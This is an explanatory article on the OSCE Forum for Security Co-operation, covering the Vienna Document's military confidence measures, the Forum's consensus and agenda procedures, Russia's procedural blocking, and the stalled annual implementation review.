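# The OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation and its politically binding military confidence measures

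## What the Forum is and what it looks after

The Forum for Security Co-operation is a diplomatic body in Vienna where 57 states of Europe, Central Asia and North America negotiate and review measures that make their armed forces more predictable to one another. It is part of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which was called the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) until the end of 1994. The OSCE has two decision-making bodies that meet year-round. The Permanent Council handles general political questions, and the Forum handles military ones. Russia, Ukraine and the United States sit in both. The OSCE calls its members participating States because the organization does not rest on a founding treaty.

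The Forum's best-known text is the Vienna Document, a set of military confidence measures that the states first adopted in 1990 and last reissued in 2011. It is politically binding, which means governments expect one another to comply with it, but it creates no obligation under international law.

### Confidence measures and limits on weapons

A confidence measure is an agreed step that lets states judge each other's military activity. For example, a government may send the others a yearly list of its units and tanks, announce a large exercise before it starts, or let foreign officers come and look. The official term is confidence- and security-building measure (CSBM).

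None of these steps requires a state to give up weapons. A state could honour all of them and still double its army, provided it reported the growth. By contrast, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) of 1990 limited weapons directly, giving NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact equal ceilings for tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. According to Glod (2025), in *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox*, the parties eliminated more than 70,000 pieces of equipment under the treaty in the 1990s. The CFE Treaty also had data exchanges and inspections, but they served to check the ceilings, whereas the purpose of a confidence measure is to provide the information itself.

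The measures are supposed to help by reducing mistakes. A government that sees troops massing across its border has to guess whether they are exercising or starting an attack, and advance notice and a visit make the guess easier. Glod calls this the prevention of "accidental" conflict and adds that the Vienna Document "cannot prevent a determined state from invading". An invasion therefore does not by itself prove that the measures failed at their limited purpose.

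The two kinds of agreement overlap slightly. The Vienna Document limits how many large military activities a state may hold, but it does not limit the size of armies.

### From Helsinki to the Vienna Document

The first such measures appeared in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Stockholm Document of 1986 took them further, and in March 1989 negotiators in Vienna began a third round, which ended with the first Vienna Document on 17 November 1990. New editions followed on 4 March 1992, 28 November 1994 and 16 November 1999. The 2011 edition, the only one since, changed little. Simonet (2022) calls it "cosmetic" in *The OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC)*, a thirtieth-anniversary study for Austria's delegation. Most of the rules now in force are therefore those of the 1999 edition.

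Kurz (2003), in *The Forum for Security Co-operation*, argued that all the standard-setting texts in the Forum's care date from after the East-West confrontation, so states could apparently agree on rules only once the rules had lost much of their purpose. The Stockholm Document doesn't fit this well, since the two blocs agreed on it during the Cold War. Simonet also points out that there were wars in the former Yugoslavia and several former Soviet republics in the early 1990s. But the Vienna Document was written mainly with wars between large military powers in mind, and for wars of that kind Kurz's observation still looks right.

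### How the Forum got its tasks

Leaders at the Helsinki Summit created the Forum on 10 July 1992 and gave it a 14-point Programme for Immediate Action. It first met on 22 September that year, with Austria chairing and 52 states attending. Donna Phelan, an American official who was there, recalled that "we really had no idea how things would work out". At first the Forum consisted of two committees, one for negotiation and one for consultation. Ministers abolished the consultation committee in 1993, and in January 1995 the states began to call the remaining committee simply the Forum.

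In the Forum's first two years, up to the end of 1994, the states agreed on a new Vienna Document, a worldwide exchange of military data, a code of conduct for armed forces, principles on arms transfers and on non-proliferation, and a catalogue of measures for calming local crises.

According to the OSCE's *History and mandate*, the Budapest Summit of December 1994 told the Forum to develop a framework for arms control and to address regional problems, above all stability in South-Eastern Europe. The Forum delivered the framework in time for the Lisbon Summit of December 1996. It rests on four principles (sufficiency, transparency through information exchange, verification and limits on forces) and presents the various European agreements as supporting one another. The Lisbon Document also gave the Forum a new work programme of strengthening the Vienna Document, helping states that have trouble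 carrying out their commitments, and making better use of the catalogue for local crises. In 2001 ministers added new security threats to its tasks and asked it to advise the Permanent Council on military questions.

The leaders who met in Helsinki in 1992 planned to bring all the region's arms control obligations under the Forum, but this never happened. The CFE Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty (which lets states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory) and the arms control part of the Dayton peace accords for Bosnia each kept a separate body for its parties. The Forum therefore had no say when Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 and left it on 7 November 2023, or when the NATO members then suspended it too. According to Glod, the Vienna Document is the main remaining part of the post-Cold War arrangement.

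### What states have promised

The table draws on Kurz's list of the measures in the 1999 edition, and on Simonet and Glod for the other texts and later changes.

| Commitment | What a participating State undertakes |
|---|---|
| **Vienna Document** | |
| Annual data | Send the others figures on its land and air forces: organization, personnel, major weapons. Report on defence plans and budgets |
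| Notification | Announce military activities above a set size |
| Observation | Let other states watch large activities |
| Inspection | Admit foreign teams that check the reported data and activities |
| Consultation | Answer questions about unusual military activities, and about hazardous military incidents |
| **Other texts** | |
| Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security (1994) | Keep armed forces under democratic control and answer a yearly questionnaire about it |
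| Global Exchange of Military Information (1994) | Report each year on command structure, personnel and major weapons, worldwide and including the navy |
| Document on Small Arms and Light Weapons (2000) | Apply common export criteria, manage surplus stocks, exchange information on transfers and national rules |
| Document on Stockpiles of Conventional Ammunition (2003) | Deal with dangerous surpluses; a state that needs help may ask the others for it |

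The Vienna Document allows inspections, but it leaves out parts of Russia's and Turkey's non-European territory, covers American and Canadian troops only where they are stationed in Europe, and does not deal with navies. The Global Exchange covers all of these forces, but nobody may inspect what a state reports in it. Its reporting categories date from 1994, and Glod would extend them to cyber and space capabilities, drones and artificial intelligence.

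Governments use the consultation measure in a crisis. A worried state asks another to explain what its troops are doing. If the answer does not settle the matter, the two can meet, and after that the Forum and the Permanent Council can discuss it together. On 14 February 2022 Lithuania, speaking also for Latvia and Estonia, used the measure to question Belarus about "Union Resolve 2022", its exercise with Russia. A joint meeting followed on 16 February, and another was held at Ukraine's request on 18 February, before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

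The texts on small arms and ammunition are more practical, because states that ask for help get projects and money. The largest early project removed 16,200 tons of mélange, a toxic component of Soviet-era rocket fuel, from Ukraine. The contractors were two Russian chemical companies, and the last of the mélange left in March 2014, the month of the crisis over Crimea. In 2022 the OSCE was still running 20 such projects, worth over 40 million euros.

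### The working parts

The Forum meets on Wednesdays in the Neuer Saal, a hall in Vienna's Hofburg palace. A plenary usually consists mainly of a security dialogue and general statements. In the dialogue, invited speakers address a theme chosen by the chair; Simonet counts about 21 dialogues in a normal year. During general statements, any delegation can raise its concerns. Two informal groups do the detailed work. Working Group A looks at how states carry out existing commitments, and Working Group B works on developing new ones, though Simonet admits that the boundary is fuzzy. A third group oversees the Communications Network, the encrypted system that capitals use to send each other military data. Each February or March, officials from the capitals join the Vienna delegations for the annual review meeting.

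Delegations mix diplomats with military advisers, and most come from the same missions that staff the Permanent Council. When Kurz wrote, only Russia kept a separate delegation for military matters. Because of this overlap, some governments have asked why the OSCE needs two bodies. Wilhelm Höynck, the first OSCE Secretary General, complained in 1996 that valuable time was lost when a conflict broke out because the Permanent Council had no authority over the mechanism for unusual military activities. States debated placing the Forum under the Council in 2001 and 2005. They kept it independent, and in 2006 gave the Council its own committee for the non-military side of security. The two bodies normally hold two or three joint meetings a year but have never taken a joint decision.

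Between meetings, the Forum relies heavily on volunteers. One of them, a member of a national delegation, co-ordinates work on the Vienna Document for the chair. A co-ordinator led the negotiations on the 1999 revision. In 2020, the co-ordinator compiled the 2011 text, the very few amendments agreed since, and all of the many proposals still under discussion.

In the OSCE Secretariat, a small section of the Conflict Prevention Centre assists the Forum's chair, compiles the data that states submit, runs the Communications Network, trains officials and manages the assistance projects. It has little freedom to pass judgment, and Glod recommends giving the Centre more autonomy to make independent assessments and take them straight to the Permanent Council.

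The Forum's chair has real but limited power. It leads on the agenda, consults the delegations and chooses the themes for the dialogues, with help from the previous and next chairs. Together the three are called the troika. The chair changed every week in 1992 and every month from 1995. Since February 2002 it has changed three times a year, because monthly rotation left chairs too little time to finish their work. States take the chair in French alphabetical order, with no vote on their suitability, so each of the 57 gets a turn about every 19 years.

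### Belarus takes its turn

The Forum's chair rotates alphabetically, and in 2022 the turn fell to Azerbaijan, Belarus and Belgium. Belarus was due to take over at the end of April, after part of the Russian invasion force had entered Ukraine from its territory. Ukraine and many other states declared beforehand that a Belarusian chairmanship was impossible, but Belarus took the chair. Ukraine's delegation said it regretted that Belarus had not given up its turn.

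Accounts differ on how delegations reacted when Belarus took the chair. Ukrinform's *Ukraine, its partners leave hall due to Belarus' chairpersonship in OSCE FSC* reported that Ukraine's delegation walked out as the term began and that representatives of partner countries followed. Ukraine argued that Belarus had supplied territory, airfields and launch sites for the attack, that this met the UN General Assembly's definition of aggression, and that such a state could not decide the agenda for talks on military security. Simonet wrote that October that the states consistently rejected walkouts in the first months of the war, to protect the last open diplomatic channels, and that one delegation left the hall on 8 June. The news report is probably the better evidence for the opening day, since it quotes the Ukrainian statement at length. Simonet may have been thinking of a lasting boycott.

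There was no lasting Western boycott. The journal of the OSCE's *1009th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2022) records a 45-minute meeting on 11 May, chaired by a Belarusian ambassador. Russia, France for the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and the United Kingdom spoke on the "current security situation in the OSCE area"; Ukraine is not listed as a speaker under that heading. A week later, Conflict Prevention Centre staff gave routine briefings on the Communications Network group and that year's Global Exchange, according to the journal of the OSCE's *1010. Plenarsitzung* (2022). At the OSCE's *1019th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* that summer, the main heading was the same, and this time the United States was among the speakers.

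So the Forum kept meeting, with very little on the agenda, and both sides seem to have wanted it that way. Simonet reports that a number of states cut their engagement to a "bare minimum", while Mattelaer (2022) noticed that Belarus kept "a very low profile". The Belarusian Foreign Ministry presents this as a success. On its page *Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe*, it claims that the "format of work" Belarus chose let it perform the chair's functions properly and won understanding even from Western counterparts. "Understanding" overstates it, given the walkout, but Western delegations plausibly preferred a quiet chair to an active one.

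The loss is clearest in the security dialogues, which depend on the chair's initiative. In the OSCE's *Letter from the Chairperson of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2022), Belgium's ambassador counted 11 that year, about half the usual number. Ten took place while Azerbaijan or Belgium held the chair, and the ambassador attributed none to Belarus. Activity picked up in the autumn. The OSCE's *1022nd Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2022) records a 95-minute meeting on 21 September, chaired by Belgium. Ukraine was back, and the agenda included its item on the "Russian war of aggression" and a Russian item on the "special military operation". Belgium could also work around some refusals. When the states failed to reach consensus on the yearly discussion of the Code of Conduct, it held a security dialogue on the Code instead.

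### What a plenary deals with now

The two rival items remained on the agenda in early 2026. According to the agenda titles in the OSCE's (2026) index of documents for the first quarter, all eight plenaries between 21 January and 18 March had one item on Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine and another on the "special military operation to demilitarize and denazify Ukraine". The plenaries on 21 January and 18 March had no other substantive items.

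Three of the eight meetings included a security dialogue, one on the rehabilitation of wounded soldiers and veterans, one on women in the armed forces, and one on thirty years of the Dayton arms control agreement. OSCE reform came up at four meetings, twice under an item that also covered the United States' contribution to peace efforts. The 4 February meeting included an item on "provocative military activities" by NATO and EU countries. A joint meeting with the Permanent Council on 25 February dealt with the treatment of prisoners of war.

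None of these titles mentions the Vienna Document, and the index shows no decision by the Forum in those weeks. Agreement was still possible elsewhere in the OSCE, since the Permanent Council approved the organisation's 2026 budget on 19 March. The titles are weak evidence, because delegations can raise the Vienna Document under general statements and the list does not cover the working groups. But the early weeks of 2026 fit the Forum's pattern since 2014. The Forum adopted 25 decisions and other documents in 1995 and 21 in 2011, but after 2014, according to Simonet, it settled little beyond the dates and agendas of its own events, apart from some updated best-practice guides.

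### Whether the channel is worth keeping

Governments that regard Russia as an aggressor still attend the Forum every Wednesday. The United Kingdom made its case for taking part two weeks before the invasion, at the thousandth plenary on 9 February 2022, when its ambassador, Neil Bush, urged the states to engage with one another again in good faith. During the war it has made that case mainly by attending, including when Belarus held the chair. Switzerland told the Forum in June 2022 that it had been "created in times of crises for times of crises". In the OSCE's *Belgium announces priorities as FSC Chair amidst Russia’s war against Ukraine*, Belgium's deputy representative called the Forum the place to discuss security despite the war. Helga Maria Schmid, then OSCE Secretary General, said that when the region is more stable, states will need somewhere to restart arms control talks, and that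 the Forum already exists.

Glod makes the fullest case for the Forum. She ranks it among the OSCE's six most valuable tools because it is one of the last places where adversaries still hold a military dialogue. The British Foreign Office funded her research, though the views are her own and those of her interviewees. Her report also gives, perhaps unintentionally, the best reason to doubt the Forum's value. She describes a notable use for five of the six tools, and most of these uses have actually happened. She writes that the Forum "can be a venue" for Russia and NATO members to communicate about reducing risks, but she names no occasion since 2022 when they used it that way.

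Others who know the Forum well are blunter. Thomas Greminger, Schmid's predecessor, found it increasingly politicized and marginalized after 2014. Simonet writes that in the Ukraine crisis it mostly listened passively to statements. In 2017 the states set up a separate informal working group, the Structured Dialogue, to discuss military risks that they could not handle in the Forum. The hope was that the group's ideas would return to the Forum and become agreed rules, but according to Greminger this did not happen.

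Still, Ukraine's conduct is some evidence that the Forum is useful. No state had better grounds to stay away, yet Ukraine limited its protest to the months when Belarus held the chair. By September 2022 it was using the Forum to put its case on the record in front of Russia. That is a smaller benefit than negotiation, and it has a drawback, since Russia can do the same every week.

Russia and Belarus also say they want the Forum to survive, and they blame others for its condition. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement* (2025), delivered at the plenary of 29 January 2025, the two delegations called the consensus rule the Forum's "indisputable basis". They reminded the chairs of their duty to be impartial and asked for "unifying topics" instead of double standards and geographical and thematic bias. In December 2025 Belarus's deputy foreign minister went further and said the OSCE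 as a whole had "ceased to be a forum for communication between those who disagree", as quoted in BelTA's *Belarus urges OSCE to initiate broad dialogue on Eurasian security issues* (2025).

The complaint about chairs has some basis, since the chair shapes the agenda, most chairs come from one camp, and Ukraine objected to Belarus on closely related grounds. But the two governments did not cite a biased chair or an improper decision, and their joint statement did not mention the war. The dialogue themes of early 2026 don't look especially partisan either, except possibly prisoners of war. The war itself takes up the rest of the Forum's time, and Russia also puts it on the agenda every week, under its own name for it.

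## How the Forum decides and amends its texts

The Forum decides by consensus, without a vote, a rule that Russia and Belarus called its "indisputable basis". The *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006) define consensus as "the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State" to the proposed decision.

The Forum counts silence as consent. The rules do not treat absence as an objection either, so a delegation that walks out gives up its veto until it returns.

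The wording was slightly narrower in 1973, at the start of the Helsinki process, when a representative had to put an objection forward as "an obstacle to the taking of the decision". On paper, a delegate could therefore object for the record and still let a text through. Müller, in *Interpretative Statements at the Permanent Council*, quotes that older version as the working rule. The 2006 text drops the qualification, and Russia relies on the remaining wording. Zhdanova (2024), in *On the discussion of the agenda for the 1091st Plenary Meeting*, a statement she made as acting head of Russia's military delegation, stressed the word "any" and concluded that a state does not have to justify its objection. She is right about the text, which does not require a reason.

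### From draft to decision

Any participating State, group of states or the chair can propose a decision. A state sends its draft in writing to the chair, who circulates it to all the others. The chair must then make sure that everyone has discussed the text, usually in Working Group A or B, before it comes up for adoption. The working groups cannot take decisions, and they keep no official records, so delegations can change position there without leaving a public trace.

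When a working group forwards a draft, the chair puts it on the agenda of a plenary as a separate item. The chair can also submit a draft that no working group has forwarded, provided all the states have discussed it. At the plenary, the states first agree on the agenda and then consider the draft, so an opponent has two formal chances to block it. A threat to object is often enough to stop a draft. In *The Consensus Rule*, a brief for the US government commission that monitors the Helsinki commitments, Schlager (2020) notes that the OSCE's chair may shelve an important decision as soon as one state says it will object.

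A Forum decision takes effect on the day it is adopted unless its text gives another date, and it needs no further approval from ministers. The Forum can amend or overrule its own decisions, and ministers or a summit can overrule the Forum. But those bodies also decide by consensus, so a government that can block a change in the Forum can also block it there.

The silence procedure is useful when a delegation has no objection yet but is still waiting for instructions from its capital. During a meeting, the chair suggests adopting a draft by silence and names the exact time when the period will end. If nobody objects, the Secretariat circulates an interim text without a decision number. Any state can then break the silence by sending the chair a written objection or amendment before the deadline, and the chair must immediately inform everyone that the draft has failed. If no state does so,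 the decision stands and bears the date the period ended.

Ministers have a similar procedure for use between their meetings, with a minimum of five days. They adopted the Rules of Procedure this way on 1 November 2006, according to the OSCE's journal of their next meeting. The procedure saves time without weakening the veto. It may even make objecting slightly easier, because a state can object by letter rather than in front of the others.

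A government that accepts a decision but dislikes part of it may attach an interpretative statement, which the Secretariat publishes with the decision. Ukraine and Russia both did this with the Rules of Procedure. Ukraine recorded its understanding that a state must read out such a statement when the Forum or another body adopts the decision, and cannot add one after the final text has circulated. Russia called the rules a modest but useful step, as befits a "fully fledged international organization". More recently, in November 2025, Denmark attached a statement to a decision on the timetable of that year's ministerial meeting, according to the OSCE's index of documents.

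These statements resemble treaty reservations, but Schlager explains that they do not limit a state's consent. A government can say how it understands a technical term, or record an idea that the others rejected, and remain as committed as the other states. This gives a reluctant government a less drastic option than a veto. The drawback is some ambiguity, because the other states have not accepted the interpretation.

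### Who controls the agenda

Some questions never go to all 57 states. The table draws on the Rules of Procedure and, for money and posts, on Schlager.

| Matter | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| New commitments and amendments | All states, by consensus |
| Budget, national contributions, the OSCE's four senior posts | All states, by consensus |
| Date, theme and agenda of a formal OSCE meeting | All states, by consensus, which is how one state can block the annual review meeting |
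| Agenda of a Forum plenary | The chair drafts it; all states must agree on it when the meeting opens |
| Agenda of a Permanent Council meeting | The chair drafts it and decides what to do if a state objects to a non-standing item |
| Recess dates, order of speakers, suspension of a meeting | The chair |
| The chair's own events and papers | The chair, but they have no official standing |

Most of the recent trouble comes from a difference between the Forum's agenda rules and the Permanent Council's. The Council's chair can overrule an objection to a special item, but the Forum's chair cannot, so a single delegation can prevent a Forum plenary from discussing a particular subject or anything at all.

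Russia has used this power repeatedly since 2023. Zhdanova cites the journals of nine meetings in 2023 and 2024 that chairs from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Canada, Croatia and Cyprus closed because the states had not agreed on an agenda. In February 2024, when Cyprus held the chair, Russia blocked a meeting on international humanitarian law. The Russian delegate claimed that NATO countries were pressing Cyprus so they could monopolize the choice of subjects, according to TASS's *Russia blocks agenda of OSCE meeting on humanitarian law*.

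On 9 October 2024, a guest speaker from the office of Ukraine's Prosecutor General addressed a Forum security dialogue on the Code of Conduct. Russia had accepted the topic, but said the speaker had turned to a possible court for Russia and its leaders, which it considered outrageous. A week later, Russia protested by refusing to agree to the agenda of the next plenary. Denmark, which held the chair that autumn, answered that an agenda containing only the standing items, "general statements" and "any other business", did not need fresh agreement every week.

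The chair must give the floor immediately to any delegate who raises a point of order. At the 1091st plenary meeting, one state raised so many that the meeting could not go on. The OSCE's *1091st Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2024) records five suspensions. The chair closed the meeting on 6 November, three weeks after it opened. Delegations sat for about four hours in total and discussed nothing on the agenda. Ukraine, the United States and six others had prepared statements for the meeting.

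Russia has the stronger case on the wording. Under the rules, the Forum agrees on its agenda at the start of each meeting, with no exception for standing items. Zhdanova's November statement cited the wrong paragraph, one that covers summits and ministerial meetings, but her December statement, Zhdanova (2024), *On the discussion of the agenda for the 1094th Plenary Meeting*, cited the correct one. Denmark could point to a different provision, under which OSCE bodies "shall keep standing items" on their agendas. That provision would mean little if any state could remove the items every Wednesday. The rules also provide for weekly meetings "as a rule". Denmark emphasized that the meetings are weekly, while Russia emphasized that "as a rule" allows exceptions.

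Denmark did not press its reading very far. On 11 December Russia refused the agenda again. This time the agenda included the closing session of Denmark's term, which is not a standing item, and the chair conceded that it needed consensus. According to the OSCE's *1094th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2024), the plenary lasted 15 minutes. The chair accused Russia of using consensus as "a weapon of veto" and invited everyone "still interested in dialogue" to an informal event a quarter of an hour later. Any chair can hold such events without consensus, but participants cannot take decisions at them.

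The UK Government's *Russia must end its war and re-engage with the Forum* sided with the chairs, arguing that ministers had given the chair the job of setting the agenda and inviting speakers, and that Russia was demanding exceptional treatment with no basis in the rules. The chair can invite guest speakers, but it can only draft the agenda, not set it.

The same problem interrupted the Forum's meeting of 12 November 2025, chaired by Finland. The OSCE's *1121st Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2025) records that the meeting opened at 10.05 a.m., stopped at 10.25 and resumed at 3 p.m., but gives no reason. Russia gave its own account in a statement it circulated afterwards, Zhdanova (2025), *On reaching agreement on the agenda for the 1121st Plenary Meeting*.

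Finland had planned a security dialogue on sexual and gender-based violence in conflicts. Zhdanova objected that the subject lay outside the Forum's military mandate and that Finland's concept note was one-sided. She also complained about the background paper, which she called anti-Russian, and about the choice of panellists. She offered to let the two standing items go ahead if Finland reissued the agenda without the dialogue.

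Only Russia gives this account, but it is consistent with what happened that afternoon. When the meeting resumed, delegations dealt with exactly those two items and finished in 40 minutes. Russia got what it had asked for, and the minimum that Denmark had fought for survived only because Russia allowed it. The rules name "security dialogue" among the possible standing items, so the chair could have claimed that the dialogue needed no weekly agreement either, but Denmark never did. Russia apparently objected only to this dialogue, since two weeks later the Forum and the Permanent Council held a joint one on fifty years of the Helsinki Final Act.

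### Amending the Vienna Document one provision at a time

Before 2011, states had failed for 11 years to update the Vienna Document, according to the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*. To make changes easier, the Forum adopted a procedure on 19 May 2010 for amending single provisions between full editions. It is called Vienna Document Plus. The OSCE's *Establishing a Procedure for Incorporating Relevant FSC Decisions into the Vienna Document* (2010) sets out these steps:

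1. The Forum adopts an amendment by consensus, like any other decision. The decision contains the exact changes to the text and carries the label "Vienna Document Plus".
2. The new wording replaces any equivalent older provision on the day of adoption, unless the decision gives another date.
3. The Conflict Prevention Centre adds the amendment to its record of those in force.
4. At least once every five calendar years, beginning no later than 2011, the Forum holds a special meeting to reissue the Vienna Document.
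5. Within a month of that meeting, the Secretariat publishes the new edition, labelled with the year.

Later in 2010, the Forum added this procedure to Chapter XII of the Vienna Document through *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No. 12/10*. States must comply with an amendment from the day it takes effect, even if the document has not yet been reissued. The reissue only gathers the amendments into one text.

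On 17 October 2012, for example, the Forum addressed a gap in the Vienna Document's notification rules. The document requires a state to announce an exercise in advance if it involves at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, with further thresholds for other weapons and for landings. Many European armies no longer trained on that scale, so they could go for years without announcing anything. Under the OSCE's *Prior Notification of Major Military Activities* (2012), a state with no notifiable exercise or activity in a calendar year must now announce one below the thresholds. It must take place on the state's own territory, within the area the Vienna Document covers. The state chooses which one to announce, using "military significance" as its guide.

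Before the amendment, a country whose largest exercise of the year involved 4,000 troops did not have to notify the others. Now it has to announce that exercise or another one that it considers significant, but only one, even if it holds six of that size. A country that announces an exercise with 10,000 troops does not have to announce its smaller ones that year. The amendment did not change the thresholds or add an obligation to invite observers.

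The Forum placed the new paragraph at the end of Chapter V and numbered it 46* to avoid renumbering paragraph 47 and those after it. This was meant to be temporary. The 2011 edition does not contain paragraph 46*, and the Forum has never produced the edition that should have included it.

The Vienna Document has not been reissued since 2011. The Forum held the required special meeting on 9 November 2016, but Russia would not agree to a new edition, for reasons that concerned NATO rather than the amendments. Interfax's *Russian Defense Ministry does not find it reasonable to bolster obligations* (2016) reports that Deputy Defence Minister Anatoly Antonov saw "no point" in an update while NATO held anti-Russian exercises and dismantled military contacts. The Security and Human Rights Monitor quotes a Russian statement that ruled out modernization until NATO gave up its "policy of containment"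 and restored normal relations. Western governments replied that a reissue would change nothing of substance. Speaking for the United States in *Reissuing the Vienna Document 2011*, Panico (2016) found it hard to understand why the Forum could not incorporate provisions it had already adopted and states were already carrying out. When Russia refused again at a later special meeting, the UK Delegation to the OSCE called the reissue a "technical and practical matter". TASS reported that a Russian diplomat, Belousov, told a UN committee that even a technical reissue made no sense while NATO was working to restrain Russia.

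The Western governments were right that a new edition would have created no new duties. That may be why Russia blocked it. The amendments stayed in force, so Russia could protest visibly with almost no disadvantage to itself. The journal of the OSCE (2016) records that, at the 2016 meeting, a delegation that had co-sponsored a proposal on hazardous military incidents asked whether there were any compelling reasons for the outcome. The procedure contributed to that outcome, because the 2010 decision required the Forum to meet and the Secretariat to publish but did not provide for a state's objection. In practice, states treated the reissue as another decision that needed consensus.

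### How much 57 vetoes weigh

Suppose each of *n* states accepts a proposal with probability *p*, independently of the others. The proposal then passes with probability *pⁿ*. The figures below give a sense of scale, but they are illustrative and do not come from the Forum's record.

| Chance that each state accepts | Passes with 3 states | Passes with 57 states |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 5% |
| 99% | 97% | 56% |
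| 99.9% | 99.7% | 94% |

If each of the 57 participating states independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to a proposal, the Forum would still fail to reach consensus nearly half the time. With only three such states, it would fail 3 per cent of the time.

Real objections are not independent, however, because many states co-ordinate. At the plenary of 12 November 2025, Denmark made one statement for itself and 36 other states. If the 57 states behaved like ten blocs that each accepted with probability 0.99, a proposal would pass about 90 per cent of the time. Negotiation also makes agreement more likely, since sponsors change a draft to meet objections and seldom table one they expect to fail.

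Consensus is even harder to reach when objections are linked in other ways. A state that objects this week because of a wider quarrel will probably object next week too, whatever the proposal. Russia refused agendas in October and December 2024 during the same dispute with Denmark, and it refused the reissue because of NATO's conduct. When such a state objects, the willingness of the other 56 makes no difference. The rule can therefore work well for years while governments are on reasonable terms, and then fail on many subjects at once.

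### Budgets and chairs

The Permanent Council has to approve the OSCE's budget by consensus, and after 2021 it agreed on none until March 2026. In the meantime, the organization ran on provisional monthly funding. When ministers met in December 2025, the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2025), in *OSCE Ministerial Council convenes in Vienna amid war in Ukraine*, described the setting as a "budget crisis and leadership gap". Unlike a blocked amendment, which leaves the old rule in place, a blocked budget affects staff, field missions and the Conflict Prevention Centre, including work that the objecting state does not oppose.

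Choosing the chair of the OSCE as a whole can also lead to deadlock. Ministers or leaders pick a state by consensus, and under the rules they are expected to do so two years ahead. Estonia was the candidate for 2024, but Russia objected, and the states settled on Malta only about a month before the year began. The Forum's own chair rotates alphabetically, which avoids such disputes because there is no decision to block. For the same reason, no state could stop Belarus from taking the chair in 2022.

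### Deciding without the objector

The OSCE has an exception to the consensus rule, known as consensus minus one. In January 1992 its ministers agreed that they could act without a state's consent in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of that state's commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The exception allows only political declarations and other political steps that apply outside the state's territory. The 2006 rules kept it in an annex, along with a 1992 decision on settling disputes peacefully.

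States have used consensus minus one only once, in 1992, to suspend Yugoslavia from taking part in decisions. Schlager offers two explanations for this: a state can usually find at least one ally to object on its behalf, and many governments see suspension as an extraordinary step that conflicts with the aim of keeping all states in the talks.

Both explanations fit Russia's case. Bujar Osmani, who chaired the OSCE in 2023, said that discussion of Russia's further participation had stalled, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE countries don’t have common opinion on issue of further participation*. He gave a legal reason, that 56 of the 57 states would have to agree, and a political one, that many of them value the meetings as a place for dialogue between countries that disagree. The legal requirement alone is probably enough to block a decision, since Belarus would be likely to object. In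 the made-up calculation above, ignoring one objection would raise the chance of success from 56 to 89 per cent, but it would make no difference if two allied governments objected.

In 1994 the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, proposed a broader change called "approximate consensus". A decision would pass with the agreement of 90 per cent of both the membership and the financial contributors. With 57 members, the membership condition could be met despite up to five objections. If the funding condition means 90 per cent of the money, states that together pay more than a tenth of the budget could still block a decision.

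Schlager doubts that states would ever give up consensus on budgets, new members or new commitments. If they gave it up only on lesser matters, an outvoted state could retaliate by blocking the budget, which she calls a form of "hostage taking". The budget deadlock since 2021 makes this worry credible.

The Assembly has also suggested opening the Permanent Council's meetings to the public, so that governments would have to answer for their vetoes. Schlager likes the idea of more transparency, which would help outsiders. The Forum's plenaries are normally closed too, and the official journal of 12 November 2025 does not record why the meeting stopped. But publicity might not change much in Russia's case, because Russia circulates its refusals as formal statements that give its reasons. It would put more pressure on governments that prefer to threaten a veto in private.

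According to Müller, the most frequently cited merit of consensus is that states give stronger support to decisions they have accepted. Schlager adds that no participating State can claim it never agreed to a rule, and that the veto gives countries an important reason to take part. The reissue is a difficult case for the argument about commitment, because Russia accepted the five-year rule in 2010 but refused to apply it in 2016. However, Russia did not use the refusal to disown the amendments.

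The other part is keeping adversaries in the Forum, and the record on this is more favourable. Russia and Ukraine were both still attending in 2026. If a large majority could have suspended Russia in 2022, it might well have done so, and Ukraine would have lost a regular opportunity to confront Russia over the war.

But this argument doesn't justify a veto as broad as the one states have now. An adversary may well leave if the others can impose new military commitments on it. Russia seems less likely to leave over losing the power to block a meeting with no decisions on the agenda, or the publication of amendments already in force. States could consent to such steps once, in advance. They did this in 1991 with the Moscow Mechanism, which lets a limited group of states send a mission to another state in specified circumstances without a new decision by everyone. The Forum could treat its standing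 items and the five-yearly reissue the same way. Russia would have to agree to that change, though, and Zhdanova has openly described blocking as "procedural leverage" that Russia will use until the chairs respect its interests.

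## The annual review of implementation

The Vienna Document commits states to discuss how they are carrying out its confidence measures at an Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting (AIAM). They did so for three decades, until the 32nd meeting opened on the sixth day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and most states refused to review implementation. The review has barely functioned since, partly because the Forum has to agree on the meeting's date and agenda by consensus each time.

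### What the states may discuss

The mandate for the annual meeting comes from Chapter XI of the Vienna Document 2011. The Forum's decision on the 2022 meeting, published in the journal of the OSCE's *994th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2021), opens with the chapter's main paragraphs. States meet "to discuss the present and future implementation" of the measures. They can clear up questions from the year, discuss how the measures work in practice, including what extra equipment inspectors may use, and consider what all the information they have gathered means for confidence between them.

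The meeting's mandate allows it only to discuss implementation. The meeting cannot find that a state has broken a commitment, rank states by their record or order anyone to do anything. A delegation may accuse another of cheating and ask the chair to attach its statement to the journal, but the meeting as a whole can endorse the accusation only if the accused state agrees.

A stricter paragraph applies to a government that has not sent its annual military data and has not explained itself when the Forum reminded it. The government must give its reasons at the meeting and name a date by which it expects to comply. The paragraph sets no penalty for a poor excuse or a missed date, but making a government explain itself to the other states is more than most of the Forum's procedures do.

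The Forum convenes the meeting and afterwards considers suggestions for improvement "as required". That phrase leaves it free to do nothing with them.

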